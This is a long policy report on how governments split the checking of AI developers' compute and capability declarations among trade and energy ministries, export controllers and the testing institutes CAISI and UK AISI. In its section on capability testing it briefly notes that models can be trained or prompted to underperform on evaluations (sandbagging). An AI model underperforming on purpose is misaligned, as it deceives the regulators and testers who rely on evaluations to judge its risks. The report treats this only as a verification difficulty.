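# How governments divide the checking of AI compute and capability declarations among their agencies

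## What AI developers declare and how a declaration is checked

Companies train artificial intelligence models on large numbers of specialised chips, and governments increasingly ask them how much computing they use and what the finished models can do. Their answers, called declarations, are compulsory in some places and voluntary in others. Verification means checking a declaration against evidence that the declarer does not fully control, such as an electricity bill, a cloud company's records or a test that government staff run on the model. Few offices are equipped to do all of these checks, and governments have given the job to quite different ones.

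### Two kinds of declaration

Compute means both the computing work that goes into training or running an AI model and the chips that do it. In a compute declaration, a developer, a data centre owner or a state reports the chips it holds or the compute it used. Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations), while a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, gives the unit of compute thresholds as operations per second, which is a rate, when it should be a total.

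A capability declaration is a developer's statement of what a model can or cannot do, usually in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology.

In the European Union, the main declaration is the developer's report of training compute to the European Commission. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer estimates total training compute before the large training run begins. If the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the AI Act, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification contains the estimate, to two significant digits, and a description of how the developer arrived at it.

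The current American arrangement concerns capability and is voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, provides for a framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

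Other parties hold relevant facts too. Cloud companies know which customers rent tens of thousands of chips, and chip sellers know who buys them. States might one day make declarations to each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works through that case in detail.

### A training run in numbers

To estimate training compute from the hardware, a developer multiplies four quantities:

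C = N × H × L × U

N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each, L the length of the run in seconds and U the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

C = 100,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

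These values are realistic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts typical utilisation between 20% and 60% and the usual length of a leading training run at two to four months. It reports that the developer xAI had the first cluster of 100,000 H100s running in July 2024. Such a cluster passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three days and reaches 10^26 in 29 days. An American reporting rule that President Trump revoked in January 2025 set its threshold at 10^26, and Erben and colleagues would raise the European threshold to the same level.

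The multiplication is simple, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. The utilisation rate comes from the developer's own logs, and the same run comes to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 4.7 × 10^26 at 60%. Anyone who misses a footnote about peak speed can also double the result. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for the number format common in training, with a footnote that the figure halves without "sparsity", a technique that skips part of the arithmetic.

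Under the guidelines, a developer must count the compute it used to generate private synthetic training data, even data it later discarded. It may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it used to train the smaller one. The European Commission also accepts an error of 30% either way, so an honest declaration of 3.1 × 10^26 could mean a true figure anywhere from about 2.2 to 4.0 × 10^26.

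A second way to estimate the same number uses the model's size and the amount of training text. For most current language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) active at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in training. A model with a trillion active parameters and 52 trillion tokens would match the example. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

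Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates and compare them. The comparison takes little work but is a coarse test. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues treat only a gap of more than tenfold as implausible enough to be evidence of non-compliance. Both estimates also come from the developer, so a careful developer can falsify them to agree.

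Outside evidence, such as electricity meter readings, is better. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, or about 150 gigawatt-hours over 90 days, not counting cooling. If the meter showed a load near that level throughout and the developer had declared a 20-day run, the other 70 days would need an explanation. Cloud companies' billing records can be used the same way, though Erben and colleagues note that estimates from such records give only an upper limit on the size of a run, and that the check is less useful when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group.

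### Why capability needs its own test

Regulators chose training compute as a trigger largely for convenience. A developer can estimate it before the model exists, outsiders can partly check it, and more compute has generally produced more capable models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which has shaped much of this debate, argues that compute is the best available first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny but a poor basis for deciding what to do about them, so evaluations of the model have to follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point more strongly, arguing that a compute figure should never settle whether a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is an imperfect guide to capability and capability is an imperfect guide to risk.

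Compute is only loosely linked to capability. Better data and algorithms yield more capability from the same number of operations. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model's declared compute then omits most of the computing that produced its abilities. Some models also perform markedly better when they use more computing for each answer after training, which a training total does not include.

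The researcher Sara Hooker has used such facts to argue that compute thresholds may fail to reduce real risks. Erben and colleagues concede much of the premise, but reply that the AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, so the threshold doesn't have to catch everything. That seems a fair defence of the threshold as a filter, but it depends on someone in government being able to judge capabilities.

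European procedure already combines compute and capability declarations. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP may argue that it is still less capable than the most advanced models. The developer bears the burden of proof and must support the claim with benchmark results, achieved or forecast. Safeguards do not count as an argument, because the procedure assesses what the model can do.

Checking capability claims has its own difficulties. A model that fails a test may still have the ability, since a different prompt or better tools may bring it out. Developers can train or prompt a model to underperform, a practice known as sandbagging. The model tested may also differ from the one customers get. Testing can't begin until there is a model to test, whereas a compute estimate is available weeks earlier.

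### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors check a state's declaration for correctness, meaning that what it declared is true, and for completeness, meaning that it left nothing out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2013) describes its task as verifying both that all declared nuclear material is accounted for and that there are no undeclared nuclear activities. The emphasis on completeness came late. A Department of Energy (2021) timeline records that the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, and that its board reaffirmed in 1995 that inspections should cover completeness as well as correctness.

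Baker and colleagues divide AI verification the same way. Inspectors would first confirm that declared compute is used as claimed. They would then have to rule out undeclared uses, in known data centres and at unreported sites.

To check whether a declaration is correct, a verifier looks for anything that contradicts it. One technique requires the developer to save snapshots of the model during training and log the data used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the verifier can then rerun short segments of the training and see whether each leads from one snapshot to the next.

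Compute accounting is the proposed method for checking that a declaration covers all the computing done at a known site. The operator proves what each block of chip time was used for, adds up the blocks and compares the total with the site's capacity. Suppose the owner of the 100,000 chips declares a single run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP over the 90 days. About 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP remain unexplained, eleven times the European threshold. The chips may have been serving customers, running weather simulations or switched off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes tamper-resistant processors that would issue receipts for such uses and for idle time without revealing the work itself.

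Declared compute will not exactly match the compute the chips performed. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Even small percentage errors matter at a large site, because a 10% error in the 90-day example is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to hide three runs of threshold size.

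To find unknown sites, a government needs chip sales records, rules that make cloud companies identify large customers, satellite images, energy data, whistleblowers or intelligence, because accounting at known sites will not reveal them. Developers can also split a run across several cloud companies so that none of them sees all of it.

Checking that a declaration is complete is even harder for capabilities than for compute. Declared chips and electricity can be compared with a physical total, but there is no such total for what a model can do. An inspector who has confirmed every ability on a developer's list still has no way of knowing whether the list is complete.

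### Five steps, and what each one needs

From the arrival of a declaration to its consequences, the work falls into five steps.

| Step | The work | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Collect the declaration and look for gaps | Legal power to demand it, or the developer's consent; chip and power records to set beside it |
| Test | Compare the declaration with independent evidence | Site access for compute; model access for capability; intelligence for anything undeclared |
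| Interpret | Judge what the results mean for safety and security | Experts in the dangerous field; intelligence on who might misuse the model |
| Decide | Rule on whether the declaration stands and what duties follow | Legal power to make the ruling; a procedure for hearing the developer |
| Act | Order a correction, impose a fine or restrict the model | Legal power over the developer |

Interpretation is the easiest step to overlook. An inspector may establish beyond doubt that a model used fewer than a given number of operations or scored below a given mark. Baker and colleagues point out that a separate analysis is needed to determine whether the rule setting that limit addresses the danger that prompted it.

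A single agency rarely holds everything in the right-hand column. The European Commission has most of the legal power, since it alone can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. But Erben and colleagues found its authority to obtain cloud companies' data unclear, and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence and cyber defence agency, responsible for determining which models are covered. The order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence, so the NSA, which has the secret knowledge, gains no power to block a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

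According to the same analysis, a single government store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data would attract attackers.

Governments assign the checking of AI declarations in five broad ways. Some leave compute to trade and energy ministries, which already deal with chip exports and power supply. Others rely on civil testing institutes to examine capabilities, such as CAISI in the US Commerce Department and the AI Security Institute in Britain. Some put security and defence agencies in the lead, as Executive Order 14409 does with the NSA. The European Union uses a regulator with legal powers, the Commission's AI Office. Elsewhere, several ministries share the work under a central coordinator. Arms control treaties provide an older model, in which each state names a national authority to collect its declarations and deal with the treaty's inspectors.

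## Trade and energy ministries as the checkers of compute

A few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, the chips cross borders with export papers, and once installed they use a lot of electricity. Trade and energy ministries already keep records of such things for other purposes, so one view is that they should also check compute declarations. The United States has gone furthest in this direction, through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. BIS collected compute declarations from American developers for a time, but nearly all its checks are now on exported chips.

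### Compute reports under Executive Order 14110

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, directing the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models and from anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry in support of national defence. Companies also had to report their safety test results, but did not yet have to follow a common standard for those tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

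BIS began by sending a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed permanent quarterly reporting in a notice in the Federal Register (2024). A company would email BIS each quarter if it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. It would also report if it had a cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to have one within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any partial answer and seven days to clarify any unclear one. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven further quarters. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

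A cluster at one threshold could soon complete a training run at the other. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example have a combined peak of 10^20 operations per second, exactly the cluster threshold, and could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. From a report that someone was building such a cluster, BIS would have learned who could soon make a reportable run. The notice also required companies to leave sparsity out of the peak speed, which ruled out the doubling error described earlier.

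The proposal was stronger on collecting declarations than on checking them. BIS would look for gaps in the answers and follow up, but the notice contained no routine for comparing the answers with outside evidence. The Defense Production Act would have allowed such checks, since it lets the government inspect premises and records and take sworn testimony. BIS also planned to ask for the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. It's hard to see how an export control office would have judged these results.

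President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had made the rule final, which ended the federal duty to report domestic training runs and clusters. A later president could order a similar survey without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the act's powers in force. For now, the compute reports BIS receives come from exporters and concern chips outside the United States.

### Licences, sales records and site visits

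BIS can first check an exported chip when the exporter applies for a licence. The main licence requirement dates from October 2022, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Since then, American companies have typically needed a licence to sell chips above certain technical thresholds to China. In May, BIS (2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence even if the company itself is outside China.

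Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny license applications to export advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for some chips, including Nvidia's H200. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must show that the computing power it ships to China will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers for domestic use. The exporter must also describe how the buyer screens its own customers and list the remote users in certain countries that the buyer intends to serve.

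Most of this relies on statements from the exporter or the buyer. The exception is a test of the chips themselves. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, advises exporters to hire independent American laboratories to measure the chips' processing speed and memory before shipment. This is real verification, although the exporter chooses the laboratory.

After delivery, BIS can make an end-use check, a visit to see whether the goods are where they should be and the buyer is using them as agreed. The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, followed a typical order. According to a government statement reported by NPR, Commerce staff noticed suspicious activity in 2024 while monitoring for diverted chips. They asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. In 2025 the authorities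 opened a criminal investigation, which the Justice Department now leads. By June of that year, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

Sales records matter as much as the visit, because without them an inspector can confirm that there are chips in the building but can't compare their number with the number the company bought.

Visits are slow, however, and BIS is small for the task, with several hundred employees to cover every kind of controlled export and only a few officers abroad. The smuggling appears to be large. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Senator Mike Rounds cited reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions above $100 million each. In March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, prosecutors charged three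 people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. An indictment in November 2025 concerned a route through Thailand and Malaysia. Both accounts rely on politicians who want stricter controls, and detected cases are a poor guide to how many chips get through.

The Senate passed Rounds's own bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, in May 2026. The bill would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their reports, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Informants could help most in checking whether declarations are complete, because an employee may know of a warehouse that appears in no licence file.

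### Checking a chip's location from a distance

The Chip Security Act would let BIS follow chips without visiting each one. A House committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026, which Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments. Commerce would choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements and location signals from the chip.

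Location signals work by timing a chip's replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key that only it holds. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A late or missing reply gives BIS a reason to visit, but it doesn't prove the chip is elsewhere, since a slow network can also delay a nearby chip's reply.

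The industry questions whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking but put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America, which cites an interview in MIT Technology Review. His account is plausible, but it comes from a supporter of the bill and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

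Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, criticises the bill's option of "periodic" audits because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The criticism seems right, but Commerce could address it by making the visits random. Relying on company statements would be weaker still, because BIS would be checking one declaration against another.

Congress has not yet passed the bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December 2026 that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would write chip licensing into law. It would require exporters to get a licence above one threshold and ban sales to countries of concern above a higher one (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances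 in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Congress could also block individual licences. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but in 2025 Nvidia and the White House got an earlier chip measure removed from one.

### Rented computing and the rule of November 2026

A location check shows where a chip is but not who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without any hardware crossing a border. BIS's interim final rule on remote access is meant to close this gap. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

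The rule measures computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Under the main provision, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would need more than a year to reach even the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

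The rule also applies to chips already in place. A data centre that was renting out this much computing before the rule appeared has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Suppliers must find out whether a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and a data centre that cannot or will not answer counts as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that the rule also covers renting computing to train models that someone then supplies to the restricted companies. In those cases, the data centre has to know something about the purpose of the work as well as the customer's address.

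The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports each shipment monthly. A report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports are the closest thing to a compute declaration that BIS now routinely receives. BIS could add them up to estimate how much computing power each American company has shipped to those five countries, and then look for chips that a company cannot account for.

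BIS's authority over rented computing is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside export control because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it assumed it needed new legislation. A data centre company that challenged the rule in court would probably cite both the earlier advice and BIS's support for the bill.

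### What an electricity meter can prove

Energy ministries check compute through power consumption, which a data centre's operator can disguise less easily than its customers. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server, the network and the cooling, twice what the chip draws alone. The 100,000 chips of the earlier example therefore need about 140 megawatts, and over 90 days they use about 302 gigawatt-hours.

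A verifier can work backwards from the meter to the largest amount of computing that the electricity could have supported:

C_max = (E / P) × H × U_max

E is the metered energy, P is the power per chip, including its share of the site's overhead, and U_max is the highest plausible utilisation. H is peak speed, as before. Dividing 302 gigawatt-hours by 1.4 kilowatts gives 216 million chip-hours, or 7.8 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 60% utilisation, the chips could have performed at most 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer declared 10^26 FLOP for those 90 days, up to 3.7 × 10^26 would still need an explanation.

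To calculate the ceiling, the verifier needs to know which chips are at the site. If they do twice as much arithmetic per kilowatt-hour as the verifier assumed, the true ceiling is twice as high. Trade records can supply this information, since sellers know the model and number of the chips they delivered. The best argument for using both ministries together is that these records can be combined with the meter, which shows roughly how hard the site was running.

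Even together, the trade and energy ministries cannot determine what the computing was for. The same 302 gigawatt-hours could have gone into one large training run, ten smaller ones or three months of answering customers' questions. The load curve gives some evidence, because a long training run tends to draw power steadily while customer use rises and falls with the time of day, but the pattern is less clear at a site that does both. To learn more, the verifier needs the operator's logs or proofs from the chips themselves. A data centre with its own gas turbines can also bypass the grid meter, so someone would have to measure the generators as well.

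Existing energy reporting was not designed for checking compute declarations. Under the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy use once a year. About 400 H100s with their servers reach that threshold, so the rule covers every site large enough to train a frontier model, except those that serve only defence or civil protection. But an annual total does not show when a site used the energy. A site that draws 140 megawatts for 90 days and then shuts down reports about the same energy as one that draws 35 megawatts all year. The directive also does not require sites to report the number of chips or the purpose of the computing.

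The American figures are coarser, because the Energy Department's statistical office collects electricity sales from utilities, which generally count data centres as commercial customers along with offices and shops. Utilities usually record a large customer's load at least every hour, and a government that wanted to check a training run would have to obtain those readings. The Energy Department has useful expertise, because its national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, but the Chip Security Act would give it only a consulting role.

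Meters are also much more useful for confirming large loads than for finding small ones. A frontier training run uses as much power as a town, but the 750 chips that trigger the November rule draw about one megawatt, which would not stand out in a utility's records.

### Domestic training and trade promotion

Export control is the wrong tool for much of the problem. Export law does not require an American company to tell BIS that it is running 100,000 H100s in Texas, but it does require a data centre in Malaysia to get a licence before renting 800 of them to a Chinese company. If the concern is what the most capable models might do, most of the computing that matters is in the United States, where BIS does not monitor it.

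Supporters of a trade ministry can answer that the gap is in the law, not the agency. BIS ran the domestic survey of January 2024 under the Defense Production Act and could do so again. This is a good argument that BIS is competent, but a weak one that its role would last, because a new president ended the duty with a signature. The survey also doesn't show that BIS can check what American developers tell it, because the proposed rule never got as far as checking.

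A more awkward objection is that the Commerce Department exists to help American companies sell. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it named both the worldwide adoption of American technology and the protection of national security as aims. President Trump has said that 25% of H200 sales to China will go to the United States, which gives the government a financial interest in approving licences, although Nvidia has since stopped those sales. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that he also called selling less advanced chips "a good thing" on the day the rule was released.

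The National's *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for not putting Megaspeed on a list of suspected smugglers, although his own department and others had wanted it listed. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had received a classified warning about Megaspeed in May 2026 and had not acted.

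The case is less clear than the critics suggest, because Commerce staff found the suspicious activity themselves, two years before the dispute became public, and their site visit led to a criminal investigation. If there was a failure, it came later, in deciding what to do. Trump defended Lutnick and suggested that Megaspeed was not listed in order to avoid a serious rift with China. Any department that answers to the president would have faced the same pressure, so moving the checks out of Commerce might have changed little. Giving other departments the right to see BIS's findings and force a decision on them could help. Something like that may have happened with the November rule, which BIS says was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

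## Civil testing institutes as the checkers of capability

A trade ministry can count a developer's chips, but testing what the finished model can do takes different skills. In the Commerce Department, the people with those skills work in a separate office, the AI testing centre CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which mostly works on measurement and technical standards. Britain has a larger counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in its science ministry. Both institutes test models before release with the developers' consent, but neither has the legal power to demand a model or stop a launch.

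### Why a civil institute

Testing a model well takes much the same skills as building one. A tester has to try many prompts, write the software that lets the model use tools, and recognise when a low score comes from a badly designed test. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that people who can do this earn far more in industry (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He wanted an organisation that could bring experts into government for "tours of duty". A civil institute can probably bring in such experts more easily than an intelligence agency, because much of its work needs no security clearance.

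Both institutes have hired well. The AI Security Institute lists leaders who have run teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre's technical staff are widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington.

Developers also have to trust the tester. To learn what a model could do for a hacker, an institute needs a version that doesn't refuse to help. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers have given CAISI versions with reduced safeguards. A company might hesitate to give the same version to a signals intelligence agency, whose job includes breaking into foreign networks and which could use the model to do so. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as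 National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that OpenAI has spoken to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power. This support is limited evidence of trust in CAISI's testing, because any developer has reason to prefer an examiner that can't block its product, and might well praise CAISI even if the tests were mediocre.

A civil institute can also publish what it finds, so outsiders can compare a developer's claims with a government test. UK AISI gives away Inspect, the software behind many of its evaluations, which lets other researchers run similar tests. CAISI lost much of this advantage in June 2026, when administration officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments.

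Supporters also value a civil body's distance from intelligence work, but in practice both institutes work closely with security agencies.

### UK AISI inside the British government

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes, so its staff answer to a minister. According to DSIT's annual report (2026), the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, has access agreements with the major frontier developers and employs more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers. Its budget was £66 million in 2025/26, and DSIT plans to give it £60 million in each of the next four years, a cut of 9% before inflation.

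The access agreements cover more than testing the finished product. The institute says its work with the companies gives it privileged access to how they develop their models and supports their safety decisions. This should help the institute find abilities that a test would miss, because knowing how the developer trained a model gives it a better idea of where to look. But the arrangement is voluntary, and a developer that withdrew would lose goodwill but face no fine.

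Several of the institute's partners do security work. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* names the Home Office, the Defence Ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was GCHQ's chief AI officer. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. A finding about hacking can therefore reach the people who defend British networks and the prime minister's office, even though the institute has no formal power to send it there. According to Transformer, these connections give UK AISI more influence over its government than CAISI has over its own. That seems right, although personal connections can disappear when people change jobs.

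### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, dropping the word "safety" but keeping most of the work. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* lists its continuing duties as voluntary agreements with companies, evaluations of models and coordination with other agencies on testing. The centre's name changed again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

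OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then, CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This figure isn't directly comparable with the British institute's figure of 30, which counts models rather than evaluations. Also in May 2026, the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the three new agreements from its website. Neither Transformer nor Hindustan Times reports that the agreements ended.

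The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings. In 2025 the department had described CAISI's job as leading unclassified evaluations, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. This matters because some dangerous abilities can't be tested with public knowledge alone. A tester checking whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon has to know which of its answers are right, and the government keeps that information secret.

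A civil institute has to get such knowledge from other agencies. CAISI does this through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce it set up in November 2024 and chairs. The founding members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health, and included the NSA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. In such a group, a weapons laboratory can write the test questions and mark the answers while CAISI runs the model.

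### One evaluation, from access to report

Both institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. Under its agreement with OpenAI, the American institute would get access before and after release and give the company feedback on possible safety improvements. Each institute ran its own tests of the model's abilities in hacking, biology and software development, and compared the scores with those of earlier models. They published a joint report about two weeks after the launch.

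The American team tested hacking ability with 40 publicly available exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system or crack a code to find hidden text. o1 solved 18 of them (45%), and the best earlier model solved 14 (35%). o1 solved three cryptography exercises that no earlier model in the comparison had solved.

OpenAI's safety report on the same model used different exercises. In these tests, o1 solved 46% of the high-school exercises and 13% of the college and professional ones. It did slightly worse than a preview version released in September. OpenAI rated o1's cyber risk as low.

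So the American test suggested that o1 had improved at hacking, while OpenAI's suggested that it hadn't. The two results can both be true, since the exercises and the software around the model differed. The samples are also small. For a score p on n exercises, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.08

or about eight percentage points, which is not much less than the ten-point gap between o1 and the best earlier model. Because every model attempted the same 40 exercises, the comparison is somewhat firmer than this suggests, but it still depends on four exercises.

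The institutes did not say whether OpenAI's rating of "low" was correct, and their results could not have shown this unless someone had first decided how many solved exercises make a model dangerous. That decision is the interpretation step in the earlier table, and OpenAI made it alone. For a closer check, an institute could run the developer's own exercises on the same version of the model to see whether the developer reported its score correctly. It could then add exercises the developer has never seen, to test whether the score gives a fair picture of the model.

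Testing has become harder since then because many products are now agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In an interview for the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the researcher Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking can record a success even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, so the tester has to read every step. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for this.

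### Where the results go inside government

UK AISI reports its findings first to the developer, which can fix the weaknesses, and also informs British policymakers and allied governments. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is good evidence that UK AISI's tests find real faults, but weaker evidence that CAISI's tests do not, because the companies write these reports and may leave out findings that are classified or that CAISI asked them to keep private.

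The US government's handling of Mythos and Fable in 2026 is a less encouraging example. The administration placed export controls on the two models, and Anthropic took them offline. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested at least one of them a few days earlier, and that its director at the time, Chris Fall, was briefed on the technical capabilities. He also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials.

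The decision formally belonged to the Commerce Department, but according to the same account it came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. CAISI's evaluation appears to have had little effect on the decision or on the later effort to reopen access.

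This account relies partly on anonymous sources, and CAISI's findings on the two models are not public. The officials may have ignored the evaluation, or its findings may have confirmed what they already believed. Either way, no rule required them to consider it. Even a good test is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a developer's declaration if officials are free to ignore the result.

### Money and directors

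Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years. The Associated Press reports that this is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer puts CAISI's annual funding at about $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million government technology loan spread over two years. It says UK AISI has almost six times as much.

Both ratios are probably right. At an exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound, the planned British budget of £60 million is $80 million, or eight times $10 million. The 2025/26 budget of £66 million is $88 million, or 5.9 times $15 million. The gap is large even at the lower ratio, and most of the leading developers are American. UK AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff.

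CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Officials and reporters have linked the decision to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In early November CAISI still had no permanent director.

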